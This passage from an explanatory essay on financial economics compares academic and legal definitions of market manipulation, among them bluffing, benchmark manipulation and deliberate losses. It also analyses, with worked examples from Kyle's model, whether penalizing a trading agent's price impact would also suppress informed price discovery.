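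In the other three mechanisms, the asset's later value, if anyone can observe it, gives some evidence against the manipulator. In this one, the later value makes his trading look informative. The no-agent price was 105, he moved the price to 100, and the shares turned out to be worth exactly 100. By that measure his trading removed an error of 5, but it actually destroyed a project worth 5 on average. In a narrow sense he did know something about value that the market didn't, because he alone knew how much more he was going to sell.

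## Where does the line between the two kinds of impact fall?

If a penalty applied only to trades that moved the price away from its later value, the short seller who got a good project canceled would escape it, so the penalty's designer needs another definition of manipulation. Economists and lawyers have proposed several, and they disagree even about some fairly ordinary trades.

### Harm to both accuracy and liquidity

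Kyle and Viswanathan (2008), in *How to Define Illegal Price Manipulation*, would call a trading strategy illegal manipulation only if the trader intends it to make prices less accurate and markets less liquid. Accurate prices guide capital and other resources to where they are most useful, and liquid markets let people pass on risks cheaply.

An informed trader makes the market less liquid but prices more accurate. A hedger may make prices less accurate, but market makers can trade with him safely, which makes the market more liquid. The definition classifies neither as manipulation, but it does include a squeeze, in which somebody buys up the goods that futures sellers have promised to deliver. In a 2009 talk on the paper, Kyle and Viswanathan pointed out that prices during a squeeze may correctly reflect its chances of success and still give producers the wrong signals. An estimator that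 measures value by later market prices could therefore rate a squeezed price as accurate.

An estimator for this definition would have to check whether P or P0 was closer to V, and how the scheme affected liquidity. The effect on liquidity is harder to see in one agent's trades, because much of the harm comes later, when market makers widen their quotes to protect themselves against more trades of the same kind. To measure it, one would have to compare λ in a market where people expect the scheme with λ in a market where they don't.

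The answer can also depend on whether we judge one trade or a regular practice. Take the trader with 2 contracts who bought 1 share and moved the expected price by 0.50. If nobody expects this, her purchase adds 0.25 to the price's average squared error. But once market makers know that such traders exist, λ falls, which makes the market more liquid, and the price is as accurate as it would be without them. In this model, she then doesn't meet either half of the definition. Kyle and Viswanathan seem to accept this kind of result. They classify quoting fake prices to influence cash-settled contracts as illegal, but not as manipulation, if it doesn't affect other people's future trading opportunities.

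### Buying at the close

Kyle and Viswanathan also defend a trade that looks much like benchmark manipulation. Suppose a trader holds 2 cash-settled contracts and wants to keep her exposure to the asset after they expire. Physical delivery would have given her 2 shares. Cash settlement gives her only money, so she buys 2 shares at the close, when the market sets the settlement price.

If the seller was holding 2 shares to cover his side of the contracts, he no longer needs them. If he sold them at the same moment, the two orders would cancel out. If he keeps them, her order has no matching sale and pushes the price up. An observer would see a large purchase, a jump in the price, and a buyer whose contracts pay more because of it. Kyle and Viswanathan argue that this observer would wrongly blame the buyer, and that the seller might be the one manipulating. The seller has increased his position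 by not selling, and the buyer is in effect supplying him with liquidity, as a market maker would.

In Kyle's one-round market, with λ = 0.5 and a starting price of 100, her purchase of 2 shares raises the expected price to 101. She pays 202 for the shares and receives 2 on her contracts, so her net cost is 100 per share, the same as if the seller had delivered them at the starting price. The manipulator, who also held 2 contracts, bought only 1 share and made 0.50. A gap penalty would charge the manipulator c × 0.25 and the benign buyer c × 1, four times as much.

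With h contracts and an order for x shares, a trader's expected profit is λx(h − x), which is zero if she buys one share for each contract and positive if she buys fewer. A designer cannot always identify manipulation by comparing the size of the order with the size of the external position, because a trader who wanted to keep only half of her exposure would also buy 1 share. Her order, contracts and profit would be identical to the manipulator's.

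Fox and colleagues would impose legal sanctions on anyone with an external interest who is proved to have bought just before the moment that determines its value. They think buying at that moment for any other reason would be highly coincidental. But the trader in Kyle and Viswanathan's example has a reason to buy at exactly that moment, because her exposure disappears then.

### When accuracy and liquidity move in opposite directions

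Fox and colleagues also object that Kyle and Viswanathan's definition is too narrow. A strategy that slightly improved price accuracy but badly damaged liquidity, or the reverse, would not count as manipulation under that definition, however large the net harm.

*Manipulating Citadel* (Fox, Glosten and Guan, 2024) describes what may be a case of this. American retail brokers usually send their customers' stock orders to an internalizer, a firm that pays the broker for the right to fill them. It fills each order at a slightly better price than the best one on any exchange. A trader can exploit this by selling shares on an exchange until the quotes fall, then buying from the internalizer at a price based on the lowered quotes. He can then do the reverse, buying on the exchange and selling to the internalizer. In one of the paper's examples, he loses $825 on the exchange because he sells at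 the bid and buys at the ask, but he expects to profit overall.

The exchange's market makers gain from the trader's orders, which carry no information, so they can quote narrower spreads. This makes it cheaper for mutual funds and hedge funds, which mostly trade on exchanges, to trade on their research. They do more of it, and prices probably become slightly more accurate. The internalizers pass much of their losses on to retail customers through worse prices and higher brokerage fees. Fox, Glosten and Guan think the gain in accuracy is unlikely to be worth the loss of liquidity, and they want the law to prohibit the strategy. Under Kyle and Viswanathan's definition, the strategy would not be manipulation.

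To apply this broader approach, an estimator would need to measure the benefits of more accurate prices and cheaper trading in the same units. A penalty for moving the price away from its later-revealed value would account for accuracy but not liquidity, which Fox and colleagues argue is often more important. If the price recovers quickly from a scheme like Mani's, it has little time to mislead anyone about where to invest. But market makers still lose money to Mani and then to the traders who correct the price, so they widen their spreads for everyone.

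People who agree that accuracy and liquidity are what matter can still disagree about a particular trade. Fox and colleagues would punish a trader who sends test orders to find stop-loss orders or a thin order book, then makes a profitable round trip. Kyle and Viswanathan list "fishing for stops" as benign, calling it a kind of market depth arbitrage. They think it evens out liquidity over time or across prices and may make trading cheaper for some people. Mani bought when the price was sensitive to orders and sold when it was less so, which seems to fit their description too.

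### What the trade was for

Fox and colleagues ask four questions before they would call a strategy illegal manipulation. First, can we distinguish it in principle from acceptable trading, and does it do social harm? Second, does it fit the dictionary meaning of "manipulation"? Third, can it make money often enough to worry about? Fourth, would a ban do more good than harm, counting the useful trades it would discourage?

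In principle, one test for manipulation is whether a trade has any purpose other than profiting from its price impact. The trader might be acting on information, investing savings, raising cash, reducing risk, or supplying liquidity. If part of her trading serves none of these purposes and she still expects to make money from it, the profit must come from the price move.

This suggests that an estimator could take what the trader earned and subtract what she would have earned from the same trades at the no-agent price. The informed trader in the matched pair made 0.50 but would have made 1.00 if her order hadn't moved the price, so her impact cost her 0.50. The contract holder also made 0.50 but would have made nothing without her impact. In this one-round market, the difference is (h − x) × G, where h is the number of contracts and x is the number of shares bought. Unlike a gap penalty,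 it has opposite signs for the two traders, and calculating it doesn't require knowing V.

The same calculation separates the pension fund from Mani. The fund's impact cost it about $4,500. At unchanged quotes, Mani would have lost $1,000 to the spread instead of making $2,000, so his impact was worth $3,000 to him. But the calculation needs P0 and a complete list of external positions, and it measures the effect of the trades, not their purpose. Someone lucky enough to sell when the price is less sensitive would also get a positive number, and so might an informed trader who sells before her information becomes public.

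Fischel and Ross, who argued that manipulation deters itself, accept something close to this idea of purpose but don't think anyone can apply it. In their view, manipulators and investors make the same kinds of trades and differ only in intent. They argue that intent is so hard to establish that a ban would deter investors, since a court might mistake them for manipulators. Fischel and Ross would still let the law punish fictitious trades, but not real ones.

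*$850,000 in Six Minutes* (Thel, 1993) defends a ban on manipulation. As *Is Stock Manipulation Bad?* (Yadlin, 2001) summarizes the argument, a rational informed buyer doesn't want to raise the price and tries to buy as cheaply as she can. Other people assume that the prices they see come from buyers and sellers like her. A trader who deliberately pays more than necessary to raise the price therefore misleads them, even though the purchase is real. Thel also uses court cases and empirical studies to argue that manipulation can be profitable and that courts can sometimes recognize it.

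An estimator based on Thel's argument would compare what the buyer paid with the cheapest way she could have bought the same shares. It would often expose a manipulator, but it would also flag an honest buyer in a hurry. Yadlin disputes the premise, arguing that some informed traders do want to move the price. Fox and colleagues add that Thel's main example, the Gulf & Western purchase, shows only that manipulation can be profitable when somebody has an external position, not that a trader like Mani can make money.

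They agree with Fischel and Ross about one case, though. Because the earnings strategy looks just like honest investing, they would punish a trader for it only with direct evidence of her purpose, such as an email. But even that evidence doesn't explain what is wrong with the trade. *Legitimate Yet Manipulative* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2019) criticizes US regulators for treating genuine trades as manipulative because of the trader's intent, without explaining how those trades harm the market.

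### Losing money on purpose

Ledgerwood and Carpenter, in *A Framework for the Analysis of Market Manipulation* (2012), look for trades that make no sense by themselves. They define this kind of manipulation as intentionally losing money on unusual trades that help set a price, in order to benefit other positions whose value depends on that price. The manipulator doesn't need a large market share. If she offers to buy well above what anyone else would pay, few people will compete with her, so her order is likely to go through.

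An estimator would have to measure how much the trader lost on the trades, find the positions that benefited, and show that the price move connected the loss to the benefit. The positions have to be leveraged, which here means large enough to more than recover the loss. Ledgerwood and Carpenter measure the loss against the trader's best alternative, so a trade that made a small profit can still count as a loss if she knowingly passed up a better one.

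This definition separates the matched pair, because only the contract holder expects to lose money on her share. It also doesn't count Kyle and Viswanathan's buyer at the close as manipulative if she buys one share per contract, because her contracts gain only enough to cover her loss. Ledgerwood and Carpenter state that unleveraged hedging is not manipulative.

Proving the loss was deliberate may be difficult. The contract holder could say she thought the share was worth 102, and trading records alone might not disprove it. Ledgerwood and Carpenter acknowledge that traders accept losses for many legitimate reasons, "ranging from stupidity to the need for immediate liquidation". They therefore look for losses that are repeated or out of character. The positions that benefit may also be hidden. The designer of a trading agent can see what the agent holds, but the agent's owner may have other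 contracts elsewhere.

Mani fits this definition less well. He has no outside contracts, and his trades make a profit overall. But Ledgerwood and Carpenter allow the losing trades and the positions that benefit to be in the same market, so one could argue that Mani made each purchase to raise the value of the shares he already had.

### Comparing the verdicts

An index arbitrageur is another test case. Suppose a group of shares costs 100 and futures on them trade at 102. Ignoring interest, she can buy the shares, sell the futures, and lock in a profit of 2. Her own impact reduces this profit, because her buying raises the share price and her selling lowers the futures price.

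At expiry, she sells the shares at the closing price p and the futures pay her 102 − p, so she receives 102 whatever p is. Her sale may push the closing price down when there is no news, but she gains nothing from that as long as she sold one futures contract for each group of shares. If she had sold four, every one-point fall in the closing price would bring her a net gain of 3, and her sale would look much more like manipulation.

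The table shows whether each trader would count as a manipulator under three definitions and under a simpler test based only on whether the trade lacked information.

| Trader | Meant to harm both accuracy and liquidity | Done only to profit from price impact | Deliberate loss to benefit a tied position | No information behind the trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed trader | No | No | No | No |
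| Hedger | No | No | No | Yes |
| Index arbitrageur | No | No | No | Sometimes |
| Buyer replacing expiring contracts | No | No, but a rule based on timing could catch her | No, if she buys one share per contract | Yes |
| Benchmark manipulator | No, if liquidity doesn't suffer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mani | Disputed | Yes | Arguable | Yes |

Fischel and Ross have no column because they would not ban any of these trades. The other authors agree about the informed trader, the hedger and the arbitrageur, whom Kyle and Viswanathan also defend. They disagree mainly about benchmark manipulators and about traders like Mani who exploit changes in price sensitivity.

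The arbitrageur gets a "sometimes" in the last column because she doesn't need to know why the two prices differ. If good news reached the futures market first, her purchases bring it into share prices. If a large hedger pushed the futures price too high, her purchases spread that error to the shares.

### Trades that carry no information

A penalty based on the last column would apply to both the benchmark manipulator and Mani, and it wouldn't require knowing anyone's purpose or external positions. But it would also penalize the hedger, the buyer replacing her contracts, and everyone else whose impact is liquidity-driven. Their impact isn't informative, but they aren't trying to profit from it.

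Yadlin notes that an uninformed trade disrupts the price in the same way whoever makes it. However, he thinks punishing uninformed manipulators would probably make the market more liquid, while punishing people who trade for other reasons would make it much less liquid. Oxford Law Blogs (2019) makes the related point that trading inevitably has some influence on prices, which doesn't by itself make them artificial.

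In Kyle's model, if a penalty cut noise trading by half, λ would double, though the price would stay as accurate as before. A remaining noise trader who placed the same order as before would move the price twice as far and lose twice as much on average, while the informed trader would earn half as much. If information is costly, fewer people might then collect it. Kyle and Viswanathan say that, conversely, more liquidity trading may encourage people to produce more private information. A penalty on one small agent would have little effect, but the same penalty on every trading program could eventually make prices less accurate.

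## Can an informed trader manipulate too?

Someone who knows an asset's value can profit by trading in the wrong direction first, selling when the price is below that value or buying when it is above. Exempting every agent that trades on real information from the penalty might protect price discovery, but it could also exempt this kind of manipulation. The informed trader in Kyle's model would deserve the exemption, because she buys only when the price is below her estimate of value and sells only when it is above.

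*Informed Manipulation* (Chakraborty and Yilmaz, 2004) calls an informed trader's strategy manipulative if she ever makes a trade that she knows will lose money by itself. She would do this only to get better prices on her later trades.

### Selling on good news

Their simplest example has one trader, three rounds, and a share that is worth either $1 or nothing. It has a 25% chance of being worth $1, so the price starts at 25 cents. The trader has a 90% chance of knowing the value and is otherwise a noise trader. The market makers don't know which she is. She has to buy or sell one share in each round, at quotes that let the market makers break even.

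Suppose they expect an informed trader always to buy on good news and sell on bad news. They then ask 86.4 cents in the first round and, if she keeps buying, 92.5 and 96.1 cents in the next two. If she knows the share is worth $1, her three purchases earn 25.1 cents.

If she sells first instead, she gets 1.7 cents for a share worth $1 and loses 98.3 cents. But when she then buys, the market makers conclude that she must be a noise trader, since they think no informed trader would sell and then buy. The price returns to 25 cents, and she buys two shares at that price, making 51.7 cents overall.

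Always trading on her information therefore can't be an equilibrium. In the equilibrium that Chakraborty and Yilmaz found, a trader with good news sells first 1.6% of the time and otherwise buys in every round. This is a mixed strategy, meaning that she chooses at random between actions with fixed probabilities. The market makers know those probabilities, and their quotes make the two plans equally profitable:

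| | Buys three times | Sells, then buys twice |
|---|---|---|
| First trade | 86.2 cents | 2.2 cents |
| Second trade | 92.4 cents | 34.7 cents |
| Third trade | 96.0 cents | 42.1 cents |
| Total profit | 25.4 cents | 25.4 cents |

A trader with good news who bluffs earns only 1.4% more than she would if everyone expected her to trade honestly and she did. A trader with bad news gains more, although she never bluffs in this example. The first bid rises from 1.7 to 2.2 cents because a first sale might now come from someone with good news, and her profit from selling three times rises by 16%. In a four-round example where the share is equally likely to be worth $1 or nothing, both kinds of informed trader bluff, and each earns about 16.5% more.

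### How many rounds it takes

Chakraborty and Yilmaz prove that with enough rounds, every equilibrium involves some trading against information. Let q be the starting price and T the number of rounds, and suppose there were an equilibrium without any such trades. Anyone who had both bought and sold would then have to be a noise trader, so the price would return to q and stay there. A trader with bad news could buy once, losing at most $1, then sell at q in each of the other T − 1 rounds. She would make at least

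q(T − 1) − 1.

In the supposed equilibrium she makes less than kqT, where k is a fixed number below 1, because her sales keep lowering the price. Once T is greater than (1 + q)/(q(1 − k)), buying first is more profitable, so this equilibrium can't exist.

The proof depends on the market makers doubting whether any informed trader is present, but it doesn't require that there be only one. If two traders have the same information and take turns at random, and the market makers can't tell them apart, one trader's bluff helps both and the result still holds.

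In *Price Manipulation, Dynamic Informed Trading and Tame Equilibria*, Takayama studies how many rounds of trading it takes for an informed trader to bluff, meaning trade against her information, in a similar market. In each round, she gets to trade with a small probability m, and otherwise a noise trader does. With up to about 1/m rounds, she never bluffs. This is intuitive, since she expects to trade at most about once and would have no later trades to benefit from a bluff. Between 1/m and 1/m² rounds, there is one equilibrium, and it includes some bluffing. Beyond 1/m² rounds, there are several equilibria, and traders with good news and bad news may both bluff at the same price. If m were 1%, these thresholds would be 100 and 10,000 rounds, although the theorem only covers values of m below some unspecified limit.

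A bluff also has to raise her future profit by more than a dollar for every dollar it moves the price. Takayama finds that when m is small, bluffs meet this condition where the price is already almost right. For example, if the share is worthless and costs 1 cent, buying it as a bluff loses only a cent.

### Trades that must be disclosed

Company insiders often have to disclose their trades afterwards. Huddart, Hughes and Levine (2001), in *Public Disclosure and Dissimulation of Insider Trades*, add this requirement to Kyle's multi-round model. If the insider's first order were a fixed multiple of v − p0, disclosing it would reveal v. The market makers would then stop responding to orders, thinking they had nothing left to learn. The insider could exploit this by placing a misleading first order and then trading an unlimited amount at the wrong price, so this can't be an equilibrium either.

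She therefore adds a random amount to her first order. *Kyle Meets Friedman*, by Yan, Yang and colleagues, gives a formula for its size. If there are two rounds of trading and she has all her information at the start, the random amount accounts for half the variance of her first order, which implies that the order goes against her information a quarter of the time.

With the earlier numbers (S = 1, s = 1 in each round, p0 = 100 and v = 101), the random part might lead her to sell 0.5 shares. She expects to get 99.82 per share and lose 0.59 on the sale. When she discloses it, the price falls to 99.65. She then buys 1.91 shares at an expected price of 100.32, for an expected profit of 1.30. Her total expected profit is 0.71, the same as if she had bought 0.71 shares in each round.

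Even with these misleading orders, disclosure makes prices more accurate. Half of the original variance remains after the first disclosure, compared with 69% after the first of Kyle's two auctions, and the second disclosure reveals v. The insider also earns less than she would without the rule.

Huddart, Hughes and Levine call this behavior "dissimulation" and distinguish it from manipulation. But her sale at 99.82 is manipulative by Chakraborty and Yilmaz's definition, because she knows it loses money.

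Yan and colleagues show that an insider doesn't randomize at all if she expects enough new information in future rounds. In the two-round case, it is enough that she expects at least as much new information in the second round as in the first.

### Trading before and after the news

An informed trader can also mislead others without trading against her information. In *Information Leakage and Market Efficiency*, Brunnermeier (2005) studies a trader who gets an early, inaccurate version of a company announcement. Other traders each know a little about the company's long-run prospects, which the announcement doesn't cover.

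Suppose the leak suggests that the announcement will add 2 to the share's value. If errors in leaks are typically as large as the news itself, her best guess is 1, and she buys. The company then announces news worth exactly 1. Other people look back at the earlier price rise for information about long-run prospects. They can allow for the announced news, but they don't know that she was trading on a figure of 2, so they attribute some of her buying to good long-run news. She knows how large the leak's error was, so she expects the price to be too high and sells some of her shares.

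She therefore profits from the leak twice. In one of Brunnermeier's simulations, where the variance of the error is ten times that of the news, she expects to reverse more than a quarter of her first trade. She also buys slightly more at first than she would if she couldn't trade again, because a larger purchase makes the earlier price harder for others to interpret. Brunnermeier calls this a new form of manipulation by an informed trader, but describes the manipulative part as relatively small. The 1998 working paper, *Buy on rumours - sell on news*, was subtitled "a manipulative trading strategy". Chakraborty and Yilmaz say this model contains no manipulation in their sense, because she never deliberately loses money on a trade.

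Something similar seems to have happened in August 1993 at BJ Services, an oil and gas company. According to a *New York Times* article that Brunnermeier cites, the company told selected analysts about weak earnings before announcing them. The analysts and their clients sold, the price fell sharply, and after the announcement the analysts bought shares back.

In the model, the leak makes the price more informative before the announcement and less informative afterwards. This later loss occurs partly because the trader who receives the leak makes errors, and partly because her trading makes the market less liquid, so people with long-run information trade on that information less. The later price is least informative when the leak is perfectly accurate, and in that case she doesn't reverse her trade and isn't manipulating the price. Most of the harm to later accuracy therefore seems to come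 from ordinary informed trading on the leak.

### The case for bluffing

Back and Baruch (2004), in *Information in Securities Markets*, let the informed trader in a version of the Glosten-Milgrom market choose when to trade. In equilibrium she follows a mixed strategy, which can include buying when she has bad news. Back and Baruch call this bluffing, and it is part of her best response to market makers who price correctly.

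Kyle and Viswanathan cite this result in arguing that bluffing is benign. They reject defining manipulation as "trading against information" because that would include routine market making. A market maker who thinks the price will rise still sells to customers who want to buy. They also argue that bluffing may slightly increase liquidity for others, and that the extra profit encourages people to produce private information.

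The three-round example supports some of this. Bluffing narrows the first spread from 84.6 to 84.0 cents. It also raises the expected profit from knowing the share's value from 8.6 to 9.0 cents, which gives traders more reason to research it. But the market makers only break even, so the extra profit comes from the noise traders. With bluffing, a noise trader who happens to sell and then buy pays 34.7 cents for the second trade instead of 25. The first spread is therefore a poor guide to what noise traders pay over all three rounds.

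Yamada (2012) views bluffing less favorably in *Essays on Market Microstructure*, a dissertation that Kyle supervised. In the model, an informed trader can gain by pushing the price away from value if some people automatically buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. The opportunity disappears if enough uninformed traders act strategically. Numerical results suggest that bluffing can make prices less accurate and that a transaction tax would not prevent bluffing. The tax makes large trades in the last period less profitable, so the informed trader tends to bluff more aggressively beforehand, while the market becomes less liquid.

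### Orders, episodes and strategies

When the trader in the three-round example sells once and then buys twice, the price goes from 25 cents to 2.2, then to 34.7 and 42.1. The share is worth 100. Her sale moved the price 22.8 cents further from that value, and her two purchases moved it 32.4 and 7.5 cents closer. If we judge each order separately, the first was harmful and the other two were helpful, but over the whole episode, from her first order until the value becomes public, she moved the price 17.1 cents toward value.

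Comparing her profit with what the same trades would have earned at the no-agent price also fails to flag the episode as a whole as manipulation. Without her trades, the price would have stayed at 25 cents, and selling one share and buying two at that price would have earned 75 cents. She made only 25.4 cents, so her impact cost her about 50 cents, just as impact would cost an honest informed trader money. The comparison doesn't detect the bluff because it keeps her three trades fixed, and she sold to get better prices than she would have had if she had bought first.

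Charging for each order could stop the bluff. If the market makers expect honest trading, selling first earns the informed trader 26.6 cents more than buying, and the sale moves the price 23.3 cents away from value. A charge of about 1.15 cents for every cent of movement away from value, or about 27 cents for this sale, would make selling first unprofitable. But a noise trader who sold the same share without any scheme would owe the same amount. A charge for the whole episode would spare that noise trader if he then bought twice, but it would also fail to deter the bluffer, because the price would end at 25 cents, where it started.

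To judge the strategy, we have to average over all possible runs, including those in which she doesn't bluff. The possibility of a bluff affects those runs too, because it makes a purchase slightly weaker evidence of good news. On average, the three rounds would remove 86.0% of the initial variance if informed traders always traded honestly, 85.2% with bluffing, and none if there were no informed traders. Whether her strategy counts as harmful depends on the comparison, because it makes the price much more accurate than it would be without her, but slightly less accurate than if she never bluffed.

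One run can't reveal that an informed trader bluffs 1.6% of the time when the news is good. The designer of a trading agent could simulate 1,000 runs with good news and expect about 16 bluffs, but a regulator usually sees only the one run that happened in the real market.

Judging each order separately would also miss Brunnermeier's trader. On average, her purchase before the announcement moves the price toward value, and her sale afterwards corrects other people's mistake. Yet the price ends up less informative about the company's long-run prospects than if she had never received the leak.

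## Would penalizing the gap also punish price discovery?

A penalty that depends only on the gap would also punish price discovery. In the matched pair, the informed trader and the contract holder earned the same expected profit from any given order, so deducting the same penalty from both leaves their rewards equal. The proof and calculations below are our own, based on Kyle's model, except where we name another source.

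### Equal gains, equal orders

Let m be a trader's gain per share before counting her order's effect on the price she pays. m is v − p0 for the informed trader and hλ for a trader with h contracts. Either trader expects to make mx − λx² from an order for x shares.

The order moves the price by λx, so G = λx whatever the noise traders do. Let D(G) be any deduction that depends only on the gap. Both traders choose x to maximize

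mx − λx² − D(λx).

The trader's motive enters this expression only through m. Two traders with the same m therefore place the same order, move the price equally and incur the same deduction, whatever form D takes, such as a square, a flat fee or a strict limit.

For D = cG², setting the derivative to zero gives

x = m/(2λ(1 + cλ)).

Without a penalty the best order is m/(2λ), so the penalty multiplies both orders by 1/(1 + cλ). With λ = 0.5 and c = 2, both traders buy half a share instead of one. This reduces the contract holder's distortion of the price from 50 cents to 25, as the designer wanted, but it also reduces the informed trader's correction from half of the mispricing to a quarter.

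The proof compares individuals with the same m, but manipulators and informed traders may differ as groups. If manipulators in some market usually moved prices much further than informed traders did, a penalty that rose steeply for large gaps would fall mostly on manipulators. But a designer would have to know this in advance, and informed traders could easily be the ones who move prices further. Mulheren's purchase of Gulf & Western moved the price by about half a percent, and an earnings report often moves a share price by more than that.

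### When market makers adjust

One penalized agent won't change how market makers set prices, but a rule that applied to every informed trader would. Write k for 1 + cλ. The informed trader now orders (v − p0)/(2λk), and the market makers' best estimate of v gives

λ² = (S/s²)(2k − 1)/(4k²).

The order flow reveals a share 1/(2k) of the variance of v. With no penalty, k = 1 and the results match Kyle's original ones. With S = s = 1, k = 2 requires a c of about 2.31. Unresolved variance then rises from 0.50 to 0.75, so prices are less accurate, but λ falls from 0.50 to 0.43, so noise traders pay less to trade.

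A weaker penalty barely reduces price impact but still makes the price less informative. With c at about 0.51, λ falls only from 0.50 to 0.49, while unresolved variance rises from 0.50 to 0.60. This follows from Monteiro and Tourky's result that the unpenalized informed trader already costs noise traders as much as any strategy could. Near that maximum, a small change in her strategy barely changes their losses, but it does reduce the information in the price.

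The penalty also makes research less profitable. With k = 2, the informed trader's average profit after the deduction falls from 0.50 to 0.29. If finding out v costs her 0.40, the penalty would lead her to skip research she would otherwise do, and none of her information would reach the price.

The next case adds contract holders whom market makers know about but can't identify, with the same variance of 4 as before. Without a penalty, λ is about 0.35 and half the variance is unresolved. With k = 2, λ rises to 0.39 and unresolved variance to 0.75. The market becomes less accurate and less liquid because the penalty discourages uninformed trading that was hiding the informed trader's orders. People on the other side of the contracts gain, as their expected loss falls from 0.71 to 0.39.

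*Insider trading with penalties, entropy and quadratic BSDEs* (Çetin, 2023) solves a similar problem in continuous time, with illegal insider trading in mind. The insider pays c/2 times the square of her trading speed, added up over the day. Like the gap penalty, this charge grows with the square of how aggressively the trader trades, though the two aren't exactly the same. The table compares the two markets, again with S = s = 1.

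| | λ | Unresolved variance at the end | Informed trader's average profit after the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round, no penalty | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One round, c = 2.31 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.29 |
| Continuous trading, no penalty | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Continuous trading, Çetin's charge with c = 1 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.38 |

In Çetin's market, even a weak penalty makes trading noticeably cheaper. With c = 0.1, λ falls by about 5%, and about 10% of the variance remains unresolved at the end of the day. The accuracy lost for a given reduction in trading costs therefore depends on the trading arrangement, but a weak penalty makes prices less accurate in both markets.

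He also found that a higher c doesn't always make the insider pay more. By his formula, her expected payment peaks at about 0.25, when c is about 0.76, and then falls toward zero because she hardly trades. Small deductions in a training log could therefore mislead a designer who looks at nothing else. They may mean that the agent rarely needs to move the price, or that the penalty has stopped it from using what it knows.

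### Charging for as long as the gap lasts

The designer penalized Mani at the end of every day. For an informed trader, the gap lasts until her information becomes public, so her total penalty is largest when she trades furthest ahead of the news. If she trades once and is penalized c × G² on each of T days, the penalty reduces her order to 1/(1 + cTλ) of its unpenalized size. With ten days, λ = 0.5 and c = 2, she buys one eleventh as much.

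A benchmark manipulator can buy just before the settlement. If the price falls back by the next day, she is penalized once, which only halves her order. The manipulator now faces a smaller deduction than the other trader.

The informed trader can also avoid most of the penalty by waiting. In Kyle's continuous market, as long as market makers keep the same λ and the price reaches v by the close, her expected trading profit is the same whether she buys steadily or in a rush at the end. Suppose λ = 1, v − p0 = 1 and the noise orders cancel out. The squared gap then averages 1/3 over the day if she buys steadily, but 1/117 if she buys only in the last ten minutes of a six-and-a-half-hour day. Her information still reaches the price, but everyone who trades earlier that day trades without it.

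*Insider and stealth trading with dynamic legal risk* (Qiao and Xia, 2026) finds a similar rush in a model of illegal insider trading. The regulator is more likely to catch an insider who trades faster, and catching her ends her trading and reveals what she knew. As the close approaches, the regulator has less time to catch her, so she may trade faster and faster. The paper also finds that higher penalties don't make up for a less diligent regulator.

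### If rivals know the same thing

Losing one agent's information matters less if other traders have it too, because competition among informed traders quickly moves the information into the price, as Craig Holden and Avanidhar Subrahmanyam showed in 1992. Even in a single round, two traders who both know v reveal 67% of its variance. If one faces a penalty with k = 2, the other buys more, and together they still reveal 57%. With five traders and one penalized, the total falls only from 83% to 81%.

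Rivals help much less if everyone faces the penalty. Two penalized traders reveal 40%, and it takes three to reveal as much as one trader without a penalty. Vives describes a market with many small informed traders who each pay a quadratic cost to change their positions. Prices eventually reach the asset's value, but slowly, and a higher cost leaves more uncertainty until they do.

Rivals who share the agent's information also shrink the gap. The proof assumed that nobody else would have traded on that information. If others have it, they would have bought more without her because the price would still have been too low, so part of her impact would have happened anyway. With two informed traders and no penalty, her order raises the price by m/3 if her rival's order stays fixed, but the gap is only m/6 if the rival would have bought more in her absence. With five informed traders, the two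 figures are m/6 and m/30. A manipulator's gap is the full effect of her order if nobody else was about to make the same purchase and nobody trades against it.

So in a competitive market, an accurately measured gap could be smaller for an informed trader than for a manipulator who placed the same order, which would considerably weaken the case against the penalty. But the gap shrinks only for informed traders whose information would have reached the price anyway. It doesn't shrink for a trader who knows something nobody else knows, and without her trades the price would not reflect that information.

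### Is the information worth having?

Some informed trading probably isn't worth protecting. A trader who reads a crop report a minute early and buys wheat makes prices accurate a minute sooner. That is unlikely to change what any farmer plants, and whoever sold her the wheat loses money. A penalty that stopped her would do little harm, but it would also apply to a trader who spent months finding out that a company's accounts were false. If the penalty grew with each day the gap lasted, it would be far larger for the second trader.

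Çetin points out that Kyle's model doesn't distinguish an investor who paid for research from one who got an illegal tip. For a regulator, the best penalty depends on how much accurate prices matter compared with the cost of trading. In the published version of his paper, *Insider trading with penalties in continuous time* (2025), a regulator with a limited budget should choose one of two extreme penalty levels, depending on the amount of noise trading and the importance of informative prices. The designer of a trading agent would have to make a similar judgment and couldn't base it on the gap.

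### Sparing small trades

A designer could compromise by ignoring small gaps, but this would still restrict the informed trader when the price is badly wrong. Suppose λ stays at 0.5 and the designer allows gaps up to 0.25. The informed trader can then trade freely only when the mispricing is 50 cents or less. With v normally distributed and S = 1, this happens 38% of the time, but those cases contribute only 3% of the variance of v.

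It would also let through some very profitable manipulation. Mulheren's purchase, for example, raised the price by 25 cents. Someone with several agents could keep each one just under the limit.

*Insider Trading with Penalties* (Collin-Dufresne, Carre and Gabriel, 2019) studies how a penalty on insiders should vary with trade size. It finds that, for a given level of losses to noise traders, the penalties that keep prices most informative eliminate small trades rather than large ones. This result is for a one-round Kyle market where noise orders are uniformly distributed, so every size within a fixed range is equally likely. In the published version, a fixed charge on any trade is among the efficient penalties.

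In the example, a fixed charge of 0.125 would make the informed trader stay out when the mispricing is below 50 cents and otherwise trade as much as before. The market would lose little information, which fits their result. But the contract holder would also trade as much as before whenever she had more than one contract. A fixed charge therefore harms price discovery less than a squared one, but it also does little to stop large manipulators.

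### When manipulation is common

If an agent manipulates often enough, a penalty could still make prices more accurate on average. Suppose the agent makes a fraction q of its trades as a contract holder and the rest as an informed trader, and m varies by the same amount in both roles. Market makers don't know this and keep λ at 0.5. The agent moves the price by a share a of m, where a = 1/2 without a penalty and a = 1/(2k) with one.

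When the agent is informed, it leaves an error of (1 − a)m. When it isn't, it adds an error of am. The average squared error that depends on a is therefore proportional to

(1 − q)(1 − a)² + qa²,

which is smallest at a = 1 − q. A penalty makes prices more accurate only if q is above one half.

If 60% of the trades are manipulative, the best c is 0.5, which reduces this part of the error only from 0.25 to 0.24. If 90% are manipulative, the best c is 8, which reduces it to 0.09. This calculation leaves out the losses of people on the other side of the contracts, so a designer who cares about those losses could justify a penalty at a lower q.

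Nobody knows q for traders in general. Fox and colleagues counted 229 enforcement actions for manipulation and 237 for insider trading by the Securities and Exchange Commission over five years, but these counts are little guide to how common either is among all trades. The designer of a single agent can estimate q better by using simulations to see how often the agent trades without information.

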